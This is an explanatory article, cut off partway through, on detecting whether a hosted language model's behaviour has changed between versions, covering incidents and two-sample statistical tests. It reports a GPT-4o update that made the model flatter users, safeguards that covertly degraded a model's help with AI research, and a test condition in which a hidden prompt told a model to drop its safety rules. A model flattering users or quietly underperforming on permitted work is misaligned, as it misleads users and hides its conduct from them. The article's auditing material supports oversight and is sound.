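# Detecting behavioral change between model versions from sampled outputs

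## What can change between two model releases, and what can an outsider see?

Most people and businesses use large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to text, as hosted services. The provider runs the model on its own machines, and customers reach it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. Providers often replace or adjust these models, sometimes in an announced release with a new name and sometimes under the existing name. Detecting behavioral change from sampled outputs means collecting answers from two versions of a model, or from one service at two times, and using them to work out whether the behavior differs, by how much and in what way.

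Outside auditors include customers who build products on hosted models. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that such a model, unlike an ordinary software library, can change without a new version number. Researchers also study these services at scale. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tried their method on 131 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) belonging to 34 providers. Regulators may need the same tools. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a public body that certifies a model after a safety evaluation and must then check, through the API alone, that the deployed model still behaves like the certified one.

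### A model as a distribution over responses

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The serving software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1, about 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score. This should give the same answer every time, but in real services it does not always do so.

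The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The model's output distribution for a prompt consists of the probabilities of all possible responses under fixed settings. Each answer is one draw from this distribution, so two answers to the same question can differ even if the model has not changed. To detect a change, an auditor has to compare the two versions' distributions using only samples from them.

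An auditor cannot sample every prompt, so the results of a comparison apply only to the prompts tested or, at best, to the population from which the auditor drew them. Many auditors also reduce each answer to a number before comparing the models. Richter and colleagues use a function that gives each prompt-answer pair a score between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score, and then compare the two models' score distributions. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, but it misses any change, however large, that does not affect the scores.

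How much an auditor can learn from one query depends on the level of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read the returned text. Grey-box access adds the probabilities of some output tokens. Access to the weights, the numbers set by training, is often called white-box access. It lets the auditor inspect the model directly or compute which prompts' outputs would shift most if the model changed.

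A grey-box auditor can read a token's probability $p$ from a single reply. A black-box auditor sees only text, so they have to estimate $p$ by asking $n$ times and counting how often the token appears. The standard error of this estimate (its typical distance from the true value) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a token with a probability of one half, 100 queries still leave an error of about 5 percentage points. Only a fraction of public endpoints return token probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues note, so much of the work on auditing has to rely on text alone.

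### What can alter the outputs

The most obvious cause of a change is further training. A provider may fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller, more specific set of examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. It may also replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, which is called distillation. Quantization requires no new training. The provider stores the weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run, and the rounding changes the outputs, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot.

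Other changes leave the weights alone. Hosted models usually receive a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's text, and editing one line of it can alter every answer. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompts of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. They also list causes in the serving layer: the graphics processors, the version of their driver software, the compiler that translates the model's operations for the hardware, and the routing that decides which server handles a request.

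Providers took some time to appreciate this last group. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the model file never changed and that he could see nowhere for drift to happen. His argument was reasonable for the file, but an answer also depends on everything between the file and the user. The following year, faults there degraded Claude for weeks.

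### The Claude faults and the GPT-4o update of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the reports to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them, drawing on the company's postmortem. A routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on one type of server corrupted the output of two models for a few days and a third for about a week. A compiler bug interfered with the selection of likely tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, dates the first degraded Sonnet 4 answers to August 5, about a month before the fix, and says the company never lowers quality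 on purpose.

The company's own tests had missed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the explanation that the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison had earlier recorded Clinton's remark about the unchanging file, which is useful to compare with this explanation.

A fault that affects only some requests is also hard to detect from outside, because unaffected requests dilute its effect. If a fraction $f$ of requests goes to a faulty server, the auditor samples from a mixture of the model's usual output distribution, with weight $1-f$, and the faulty one, with weight $f$. Suppose a model normally refuses 10% of the prompts in a set and a fault raises this to 60%. If the fault reaches 16% of requests, the overall refusal rate rises only to 18%.

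The second well-documented case of 2025 came from training. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and completed it the next day. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and on Monday the company started a rollback that took about a day.

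OpenAI knew it had changed the model, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the behavior that had changed. Its offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, though some expert testers had said that the behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so almost everyone outside the company received it without notice.

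### Two cases from 2026

More recent cases show that what an auditor can detect depends heavily on where the samples are taken. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), three changes made Claude Code, the company's programming tool, worse during March and April of that year. On March 4 the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. On March 26 it shipped a bug that, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. This last change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run afterwards showed a 3% drop.

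None of this affected the API. An auditor who sampled the models there every day would have correctly found no change, even while Claude Code users were getting worse answers from the same models. An auditor who tested Claude Code itself would still have missed the deletion bug if they sent only single prompts in fresh sessions. Anthropic also says it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, because each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule.

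A change can also depend on the topic of the prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, its safeguards covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that the company dropped this policy after protests. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, the document that accompanies a release, but users got no notice when the limits applied. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's promise to make the safeguards visible. Outputs sampled from a prompt set without questions on building language models would have shown no trace of the safeguards.

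### Telling a change from chance

A model's answers vary from run to run, so two samples can differ even when the model has not changed. Chishti and colleagues ran each of 25 prompts three to five times on several Claude models and found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests on one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. It may have been, but the evidence is weak, because a model that fails such a test one time in five will still pass it five times in a row about a third of the time. They also list ordinary randomness among the possible causes of drift, along with new weights, new safety policies and changes in the serving system, and note that a customer can rarely tell which is responsible.

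In a statistical test, the auditor starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that both samples come from the same output distribution, and calculates how surprising the data would be if it were true. Chauvin and colleagues write the null hypothesis as a statement about the model's parameters, $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, but an outsider can test only the distribution of outputs. The test may therefore reject the null hypothesis when only the system prompt has changed, and it may miss a change to the weights that doesn't affect the answers to the chosen prompts.

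Suppose the old version refused 10 of 100 prompts and the new version 18 of 100. Pooling the samples gives 28 refusals in 200 answers, or 14%. If both versions really refuse 14% of the time and the answers are independent, the difference between two samples of 100 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.14 \times 0.86 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.049$$

The observed difference of 0.08 is about 1.63 times the standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, chance produces a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. This probability is the two-sided p-value. Chance therefore remains a plausible explanation, even though refusals have nearly doubled. The p-value is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which would also depend on how likely a change seemed before the data were collected.

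The auditor chooses a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and reports a change when the p-value falls below it. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, which is the probability of reporting a change when there is none. Power, the probability of reporting a change that is there, is low in the example. If the true refusal rates are 10% and 18%, a test with 100 answers from each version and a threshold of 0.05 detects the change only about 37% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes roughly 300 answers from each version. If the auditor had seen 30 refusals in 300 answers and 54 in 300, the same proportions as before, the p-value would have been about 0.005. A result of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the reader knows how large a change the test could have detected.

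### Silent changes and announced releases

An auditor may want to know whether anything changed, how much it changed, or what changed. Whether anything changed is worth testing when a service is supposed to stay the same, because the null hypothesis of no change may well be true. Rejecting it therefore gives the auditor new information, but a false alarm can lead a customer or regulator to pursue a fault that does not exist.

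When a provider announces a model with new weights, its output distribution almost certainly differs from the old model's on any broad prompt set, so the null hypothesis of no change is false before the auditor sends a single prompt. With enough answers the test will reject it, and if it doesn't, the most likely reason is a small sample. To decide whether to adopt the new version, a customer needs to know the size of the difference on the tasks that matter and have a description of it that can be checked on new outputs, because a rejection only shows that some difference exists.

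One remedy is to test for a change larger than some tolerance. Richter and colleagues replace the usual null hypothesis with the assumption that the distance between the two distributions of behavior scores is at most $\epsilon$. A regulator checking a certified model might set $\epsilon$ to zero, which allows no change, while a developer who keeps updating a model would set it higher. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise count a difference as a behavioral shift only above a threshold that depends on the application. In their invented example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 80%, 90% and 20% of the cases that call for it. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the second update counts as a shift. No test can determine the right threshold, so someone has to choose it by judging the consequences of a change.

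Ciaperoni and colleagues distinguish detecting a shift from explaining it, by which they mean describing what changed inside the model. Explaining a shift generally requires more than text. A black-box auditor can establish, for example, that a model recommends urgent care less often, and for which kinds of patient, but usually not whether the cause was training, a system prompt or a misrouted request.

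All of these comparisons require either that the provider still serves the earlier version or that the auditor has kept a reference sample, a stored set of its outputs. Chauvin and colleagues' procedure has an initialization stage that records the model's answers and a detection stage that the auditor can repeat later. The record should include the exact prompts, the temperature, any system prompt, the model's identifier and the time of each query. Chishti and colleagues used Claude's web interface, which showed no fixed version number, so they could log only the visible model name and the time.

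The size of the reference sample matters too, because nobody can enlarge it once the old version is gone. If 10 of 100 stored answers are refusals, the estimate of the old refusal rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, however many answers the auditor collects from the new version. The time available to collect a sample can also be very short. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for only about four days, and an auditor who saved none of its answers in that time has no sample to compare with other versions.

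## How does a two-sample test decide whether two sets of outputs differ?

An auditor who does not know in advance which feature to count, such as refusals, has to compare whole answers. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so many two-sample tests measure how similar the answers are. If the model has not changed, an old answer should resemble a new answer about as closely as it resembles another old one. If it has changed, two answers from the same version should on average be more alike than two from different versions.

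### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) expresses this comparison as a number. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used it to build a test for hosted language models. They define it as

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions of the old and new versions, and $z$ is a prompt with an answer to it. The kernel $k$ gives each pair of answers a similarity score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws. The formula adds the average similarity of two old answers to that of two new answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity of an old answer and a new one. If $P=Q$, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Gao and colleagues set the similarity to zero when two answers come from different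 prompts, so only pairs of answers to the same prompt affect the result.

Because this quantity is a squared distance, statisticians often call it the squared MMD, as *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) does. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features of an answer. Averaging these features over all of a version's answers gives one point for that version, and the formula gives the squared distance between the two versions' points. The auditor doesn't have to write out the features, since the kernel gives the similarities directly.

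To estimate the MMD, the auditor replaces each expectation with an average over the collected answers. They leave out the comparison of each answer with itself because it would inflate the similarity within a sample. The estimate varies around the true value, which is zero when the versions are the same, so it can be negative.

Suppose each version has given two answers of three tokens to one prompt, and let similarity be the share of positions at which the tokens match. The old answers are "a b c" and "a b d", and the new ones are "a e c" and "f e c". The old answers match at two of three positions, and so do the new ones. The four pairs of an old and a new answer have similarities of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which average 1/3. The statistic is

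$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}-2\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{3}$$

This number means little until the auditor knows how large the statistic tends to be when nothing has changed.

### The permutation test

A permutation test checks this by reassigning the version labels. If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the four answers into two pairs is equally likely. There are three such divisions, and the observed one gives a statistic of 2/3. Pairing "a b c" with "a e c" leaves "a b d" with "f e c", which share no tokens, and the statistic is 2/3 + 0 − 2(1/2) = −1/3. Pairing "a b c" with "f e c" gives 1/3 + 1/3 − 2(1/2), which is also −1/3. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the observed 2/3, so here it is 1/3.

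With two answers from each version, the p-value can never be lower than one third, because the observed division is always one of the three possible divisions. The test therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however different the versions are. Three answers from each version allow ten divisions and a minimum p-value of 10%. Four from each allow 35 divisions and a minimum of about 2.9%.

Real samples have too many possible divisions to list, so the auditor shuffles the labels at random several hundred or a thousand times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. Counting the observed division as one of the shuffles is good practice because otherwise the p-value can be exactly zero.

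The test needs no formula for how the statistic varies by chance, and its false-alarm rate holds for any kernel and any sample size. It does assume that the answers are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data under the null hypothesis. When an auditor collects a fixed number of answers to each prompt, only answers to the same prompt are exchangeable. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test that compares which software tools models call, therefore shuffles the labels separately within each prompt.

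Gao and colleagues could run the reference models themselves, so they obtained most of their p-values by drawing both samples from the old version a thousand times and recording the statistic each time. This shows directly how the statistic behaves when the model hasn't changed, but it requires far more answers from the old version than a stored reference sample usually contains. They repeated the experiments on two models with permutation tests instead and found similar power.

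### Choosing a kernel

The kernel determines which differences a test can detect and how many answers it needs. Gao and colleagues compared three kernels for text. In the table, $n_s(y)$ is the number of times the token sequence $s$ occurs in the answer $y$, and $y_i$ is the token at position $i$.

| Kernel | Similarity of $y$ and $y'$ | Score for "a b c" and "a b d" | Can detect every difference, given enough answers |
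|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $\mathbf{1}\{y=y'\}$ | 0 | Yes |
| All-substrings | $\sum_s n_s(y)\,n_s(y')$ | 3 | Yes |
| Hamming | $\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$ | 2 | No |

The one-hot kernel scores two answers 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts every sequence that the two answers share, wherever it occurs. In the table, the shared sequences are "a", "b" and "a b". The Hamming kernel pads the shorter answer and counts the positions where the two answers match. The worked example used the Hamming kernel, divided by the length of the answers.

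One-hot and all-substrings kernels are universal, meaning the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Hamming kernel lacks this property because it only captures how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the old version answers "a b" or "c d" with equal probability, and the new version answers "a d" or "c b" with equal probability. The two versions never give the same answer, but each token appears at each position equally often in both, so the Hamming MMD is zero.

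In practice the Hamming kernel usually does better, because universality guarantees success only with unlimited data. With the one-hot kernel, the test gains information only from exact repeats. The four answers in the worked example are all different, so every similarity would be zero, the statistic would be zero for every division, and the p-value would be 1. Repeats are rare in longer text too, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, and Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Gao and colleagues tested a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, collecting an average of 10 answers to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change 5% of the time with the one-hot kernel and 93% of the time with the Hamming kernel. On coding prompts, where exact repeats are probably more common, the rates were 77% and 100%.

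The survey *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) makes the same point more generally: even a test that would detect any difference given enough samples cannot reliably tell distributions apart at a fixed sample size. The all-substrings kernel is less affected by the lack of repeats, but it was so slow that Gao and colleagues ran a fifth as many simulations with it.

They also tried a kernel based on Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. With this kernel, the test detected 4-bit rounding of Llama-3 8B only 15% of the time. The similarity this kernel assigns shrinks exponentially with the number of edits and is close to zero for almost any two long answers, so the kernel probably behaves much like the one-hot kernel.

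One-hot kernels work well when there are few possible outputs. Wang and colleagues gave models a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, along with several tools that could do the job equally well, and recorded which tool the model called. They used 20 such tasks and collected 50 responses per task. Each task typically had four to six possible outcomes, so the same outcomes kept recurring. Here the MMD reduces to the sum of squared differences between outcome frequencies. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself.

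### What the Hamming test can detect

Gao and colleagues measured the power of their test on models they had altered, either by rounding the weights to 16, 8 or 4 bits or by adding a watermark, which biases the choice of words so that software can later recognize the text. They took 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian, and asked the models to continue them. Each sample contained 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens, an average of 10 per prompt, generated at temperature 1. They set the significance threshold at 5% and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of prompts.

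The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across these alterations, the highest of the tests compared, but power varied a lot between models. The last column of the table compares each model with itself, so it shows the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
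| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

When Gemma-2 9B's weights were rounded to 8 bits, the test reported a change no more often than when nothing had changed. It always detected the same kind of rounding in the two largest models. An auditor who gets a negative result can't know whether the test would have detected a change unless they can alter a copy of the model and measure how often the test detects the alteration.

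The test was also weak at detecting fp16, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Its power started low and rose slowly as the sample grew from 10 to 100 answers per prompt, while tests that count exact repeats could reach full power with enough answers. The two precisions evidently differ in features that the Hamming kernel leaves out. Few auditors would object to fp16, which is a common way to run a model, but the test could miss other changes for the same reason.

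The choice of prompts also affected power. In one set of runs, the test always detected 8-bit rounding with prompts from French or Spanish Wikipedia, but only 11% of the time with English prompts. Adding prompts raised power if the auditor still collected 10 answers to each. Enlarging only the reference sample, up to 400 answers per prompt, helped slightly.

To see whether the test could detect fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on further Wikipedia passages and another on computer code, using 1,000 examples and a low learning rate. After one epoch (one pass through the examples, or 42 weight updates), the test detected either change more than half the time. The prompts were all from Wikipedia, so training on code had measurably changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles. Auditors may therefore not need to guess the subject of the new training data.

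These results depend on access to the tokens. Many services return only text, and models that split text into different tokens have to be compared character by character. Fifty tokens then become about 1,000 characters, and one extra character near the beginning misaligns everything after it. For Llama-3 8B, switching from tokens to characters reduced the test's power from 100% to 62% for the watermark, from 93% to 38% for 4-bit weights and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit weights. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of 10 raised all three to at least 96%. Even with characters, the test detected replacement by a different model every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was around 75% in the harder cases.

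In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on smaller changes. They made 58 variants of each of five models by fine-tuning them for as little as one step, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with a changed model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Hamming test scored 0.67 overall, and for deleted weights it reached 0.9 only when half of them had been removed. Each test used about 49,000 tokens, so hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices would have cost $146 a year for one endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues have since developed probes that cost about a thirtieth as much.

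### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints in 2024

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and in 2024 many companies sold access to copies they hosted. Customers could not tell whether those copies were unaltered. In July and August of that year, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They compared each endpoint with a trusted copy rather than comparing the same endpoint on two dates, but the test is the same.

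Running the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 is normal practice, so they counted both versions as unaltered. Their composite null hypothesis was that the endpoint matches either the 32-bit model or the 16-bit model. They tested the endpoint against each and reported a difference only if both p-values fell below the threshold. This limits false alarms because if the endpoint serves the 32-bit model, for example, both tests can reject no more often than the 32-bit test does alone. The drawback is lower power, since a change must now be detected against both references.

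The researchers compared text character by character, using 10 answers per prompt. They tested the smaller models on Wikipedia passages, coding problems and chat requests, and the larger ones on Wikipedia alone. They set the significance threshold at 1% and divided it by three to allow for the three sets of prompts (a Bonferroni correction). They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected the null hypothesis. Auditing an endpoint with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93.

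The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, all four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Passing was weaker evidence than failing. When Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to models they had altered themselves, it always flagged 4-bit weights, but it never flagged 8-bit weights in Llama-3 8B and flagged them only 12% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. The company Together passed on all four models even though it had disclosed that it used quantization. The paper notes that its co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together and that the company did not see the results before publication.

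An endpoint that failed the test was not necessarily worse than the reference. The test rejected both Fireworks' and Perplexity's endpoints for Llama-3.1 8B. On the coding problems, Fireworks' endpoint had an accuracy of 68% and Perplexity's had 6%, compared with 67% for the full-precision weights. Separately from the test's decision, the MMD estimate can also measure the size of a difference. These results describe the companies' services in the summer of 2024. Anyscale, one of the nine companies, withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting samples.

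### Energy distance on embeddings

Two answers can say the same thing in different words and have hardly any matching positions. Embeddings offer a way around this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar content tend to get nearby lists. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, convert answers to embeddings and compare them by energy distance:

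$$E(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

$X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of old answers, $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of new ones, and the double bars denote the distance between two embeddings. The formula is the MMD with similarity replaced by negative distance, and *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) treats energy distance as a special case of MMD. The auditor has no kernel settings to choose but still has to choose an embedding model. This choice matters just as much, because no later step can distinguish two different answers that get the same embedding.

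Leshin and colleagues take a "fingerprint" of an endpoint by sending it 800 short requests, each using only a few tokens. They compute the energy distance for each prompt, add up the results and obtain a p-value by shuffling the labels within each prompt. In their trials, they ran models on their own server and changed one thing at a time. The system reported a change at the next fingerprint when they replaced Qwen with Llama, moved to a newer version of Qwen, switched the software that ran the model or rounded the weights to 8 bits. It needed 18 fingerprints, accumulating evidence from one to the next, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

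The trials covered only a few changes, and the researchers did not run the Hamming test on the same changes, so it isn't clear which method needs fewer answers. Embeddings also have many dimensions, and *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* reports research in which kernel tests lost power as the number of dimensions grew.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on features of the text

A simpler approach is to reduce each answer to one number, such as its word count, and compare the distributions of that number. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this with the statistic

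$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_1(x)-F_2(x)\rvert$$

where $F_1(x)$ is the share of old answers with a value of at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share for the new answers. If 40% of the old answers but only 10% of the new ones have 100 words or fewer, $D$ is at least 0.3. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can detect a change in their spread even if the average stays the same.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied the test to 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. They compared features such as word count, sentiment, vocabulary variety and readability. As a check, they split each model's texts in half and compared the halves on how well GPT-2, another older model, predicted them. None of the five tests falsely reported a difference.

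They then mixed texts from two models, as happens when a provider replaces a model while the auditor is collecting answers. With samples of 11,000 texts, the test on word counts detected a shift of 3 percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a shift of 2 points. With 22,000 texts, it detected a shift of 2 points 84% of the time. Small shifts are hard to detect because, apart from chance, a shift of 1 percentage point can't produce a $D$ above 0.01, while at a 5% significance level the test needs a $D$ of about 0.018 with 11,000 texts in each sample and about 0.013 with 22,000.

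Two details of the experiment make these results hard to generalize. The newer model wrote about 284 tokens per text and the older one about 107, so word count distinguished this pair unusually well. The larger samples also used every available text, so neighboring mixtures shared nearly all of their contents. With independent samples, chance differences would make the drop from almost certain detection to none less abrupt.

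An auditor seldom knows in advance which feature will change. Dima and colleagues tested all the features with a Bonferroni correction and reliably detected shifts of 4 points with 11,000 texts and 3 points with 22,000. They also tried Fisher's method, which combines $k$ p-values into the statistic $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$ and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. It did equally well on word count, sentiment and vocabulary. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, so it can produce extra false alarms when features of the same text are correlated, as they often are.

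The test's main advantage is that a rejection identifies the feature that changed. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal system prompt, then 3,000 more after adding a line that told it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test detected the change easily. Changing the phrase to "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48, which few people would have predicted from reading the prompt.

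The method needs thousands of answers, whereas the Hamming test used 250, though the two experiments looked for very different changes. The method would also miss a model that starts giving wrong dates in sentences of the same length and tone.

### The rank-based uniformity test

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model can measure how typical each of the service's answers is of that copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the service once and to their own copy 100 times. They use the copy to score all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, they find its rank among the copy's possible next tokens, with the most probable ranked first. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up of likely tokens scores low.

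Next they work out where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. For prompt $i$, with $m$ local answers, its rank is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{number of local answers with a lower score}+U_i\times\text{number of ties}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 of the 100 local answers score lower and none tie, the rank is 0.37. When the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks and evenly spaced values, checks whether they do.

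Zhu and colleagues compared this rank-based test with the Hamming test, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all and averaged the power over these shares. For 4-bit weights, the rank-based test averaged 39% on Gemma, 59% on Mistral and 64% on Llama, while the Hamming test averaged 21%, 50% and 63%. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit weights. When a hidden system prompt contained an instruction to drop the model's safety rules, the rank-based test averaged between 86% and 90% and the Hamming test between 75% and 82%. However, the Hamming test had only 10 prompts here, and Gao and colleagues had found that its power rises with the number of prompts.

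Sending each prompt only once also makes the audit harder to recognize. A provider that wanted to cheat could detect a question sent ten times and route it to the genuine model, but a hundred different everyday questions look like normal traffic.

The rank-based test is also less sensitive to trivial formatting differences. One host of Mistral left out the space at the start of every answer, and the Hamming test, which compares characters by position, reported a difference every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the Hamming test reported a difference only 21% of the time, close to the rank-based test's 19%. Auditors who use a Hamming kernel should therefore strip leading spaces before comparing outputs, unless the spaces matter to them.

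Only someone with a trusted copy of the reference model can use the test. The score depends on the probabilities that model assigns to another system's text, and a stored set of old answers does not contain them. An auditor can check a hosted Llama model against the published weights. Outside auditors could not have used the test to compare GPT-4o before and after the sycophantic update, because nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of either version. An auditor comparing two releases of a closed model has to use a test that works on saved text, such as the Hamming test, energy distance or Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.

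Any test on text can also reject for a reason the auditor does not care about. Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing their weights. The Hamming test reported a difference in 67% of these comparisons, the rank-based test in 53%, and their own test on tool choices in only 7%. They count all of these as false alarms because they want to know whether a provider has substituted another model. For a customer who wants to know whether the answers have changed, most of these rejections would be correct, and the tool-choice test would have missed the change.

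## Can a trained classifier detect the change?

An auditor can train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to predict which version produced an answer. If it does better than guessing on answers it has not seen, the two output distributions differ. Unlike a Hamming or Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, this method doesn't require the auditor to decide beforehand which features of an answer to compare. The idea dates from at least 2003, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) works out its statistical properties.

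### The classifier two-sample test

The auditor labels each answer from the old version 0 and each answer from the new version 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. The classifier is trained on the training set and then estimates the probability that each held-out answer came from the new version. An estimate above one half counts as a prediction of "new". The test statistic is accuracy, the share of held-out answers classified correctly.

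If the model has not changed, the text contains no information about the label, so each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the classifier has learned. With $n$ independent held-out answers, the accuracy is then approximately normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. For 400 answers the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the accuracy exceeds

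$$0.5+1.645\times 0.025\approx 0.541$$

This means at least 217 correct predictions out of 400. Accuracy on the training part is useless here, because a flexible classifier can memorize the training answers and label them all correctly even when both samples come from the same model.

### Accuracy and total variation distance

Let $A$ be the set of answers that the classifier attributes to the new version. If half of the held-out answers come from each version, the expected accuracy is

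$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)+\tfrac12 Q(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(Q(A)-P(A)\bigr)$$

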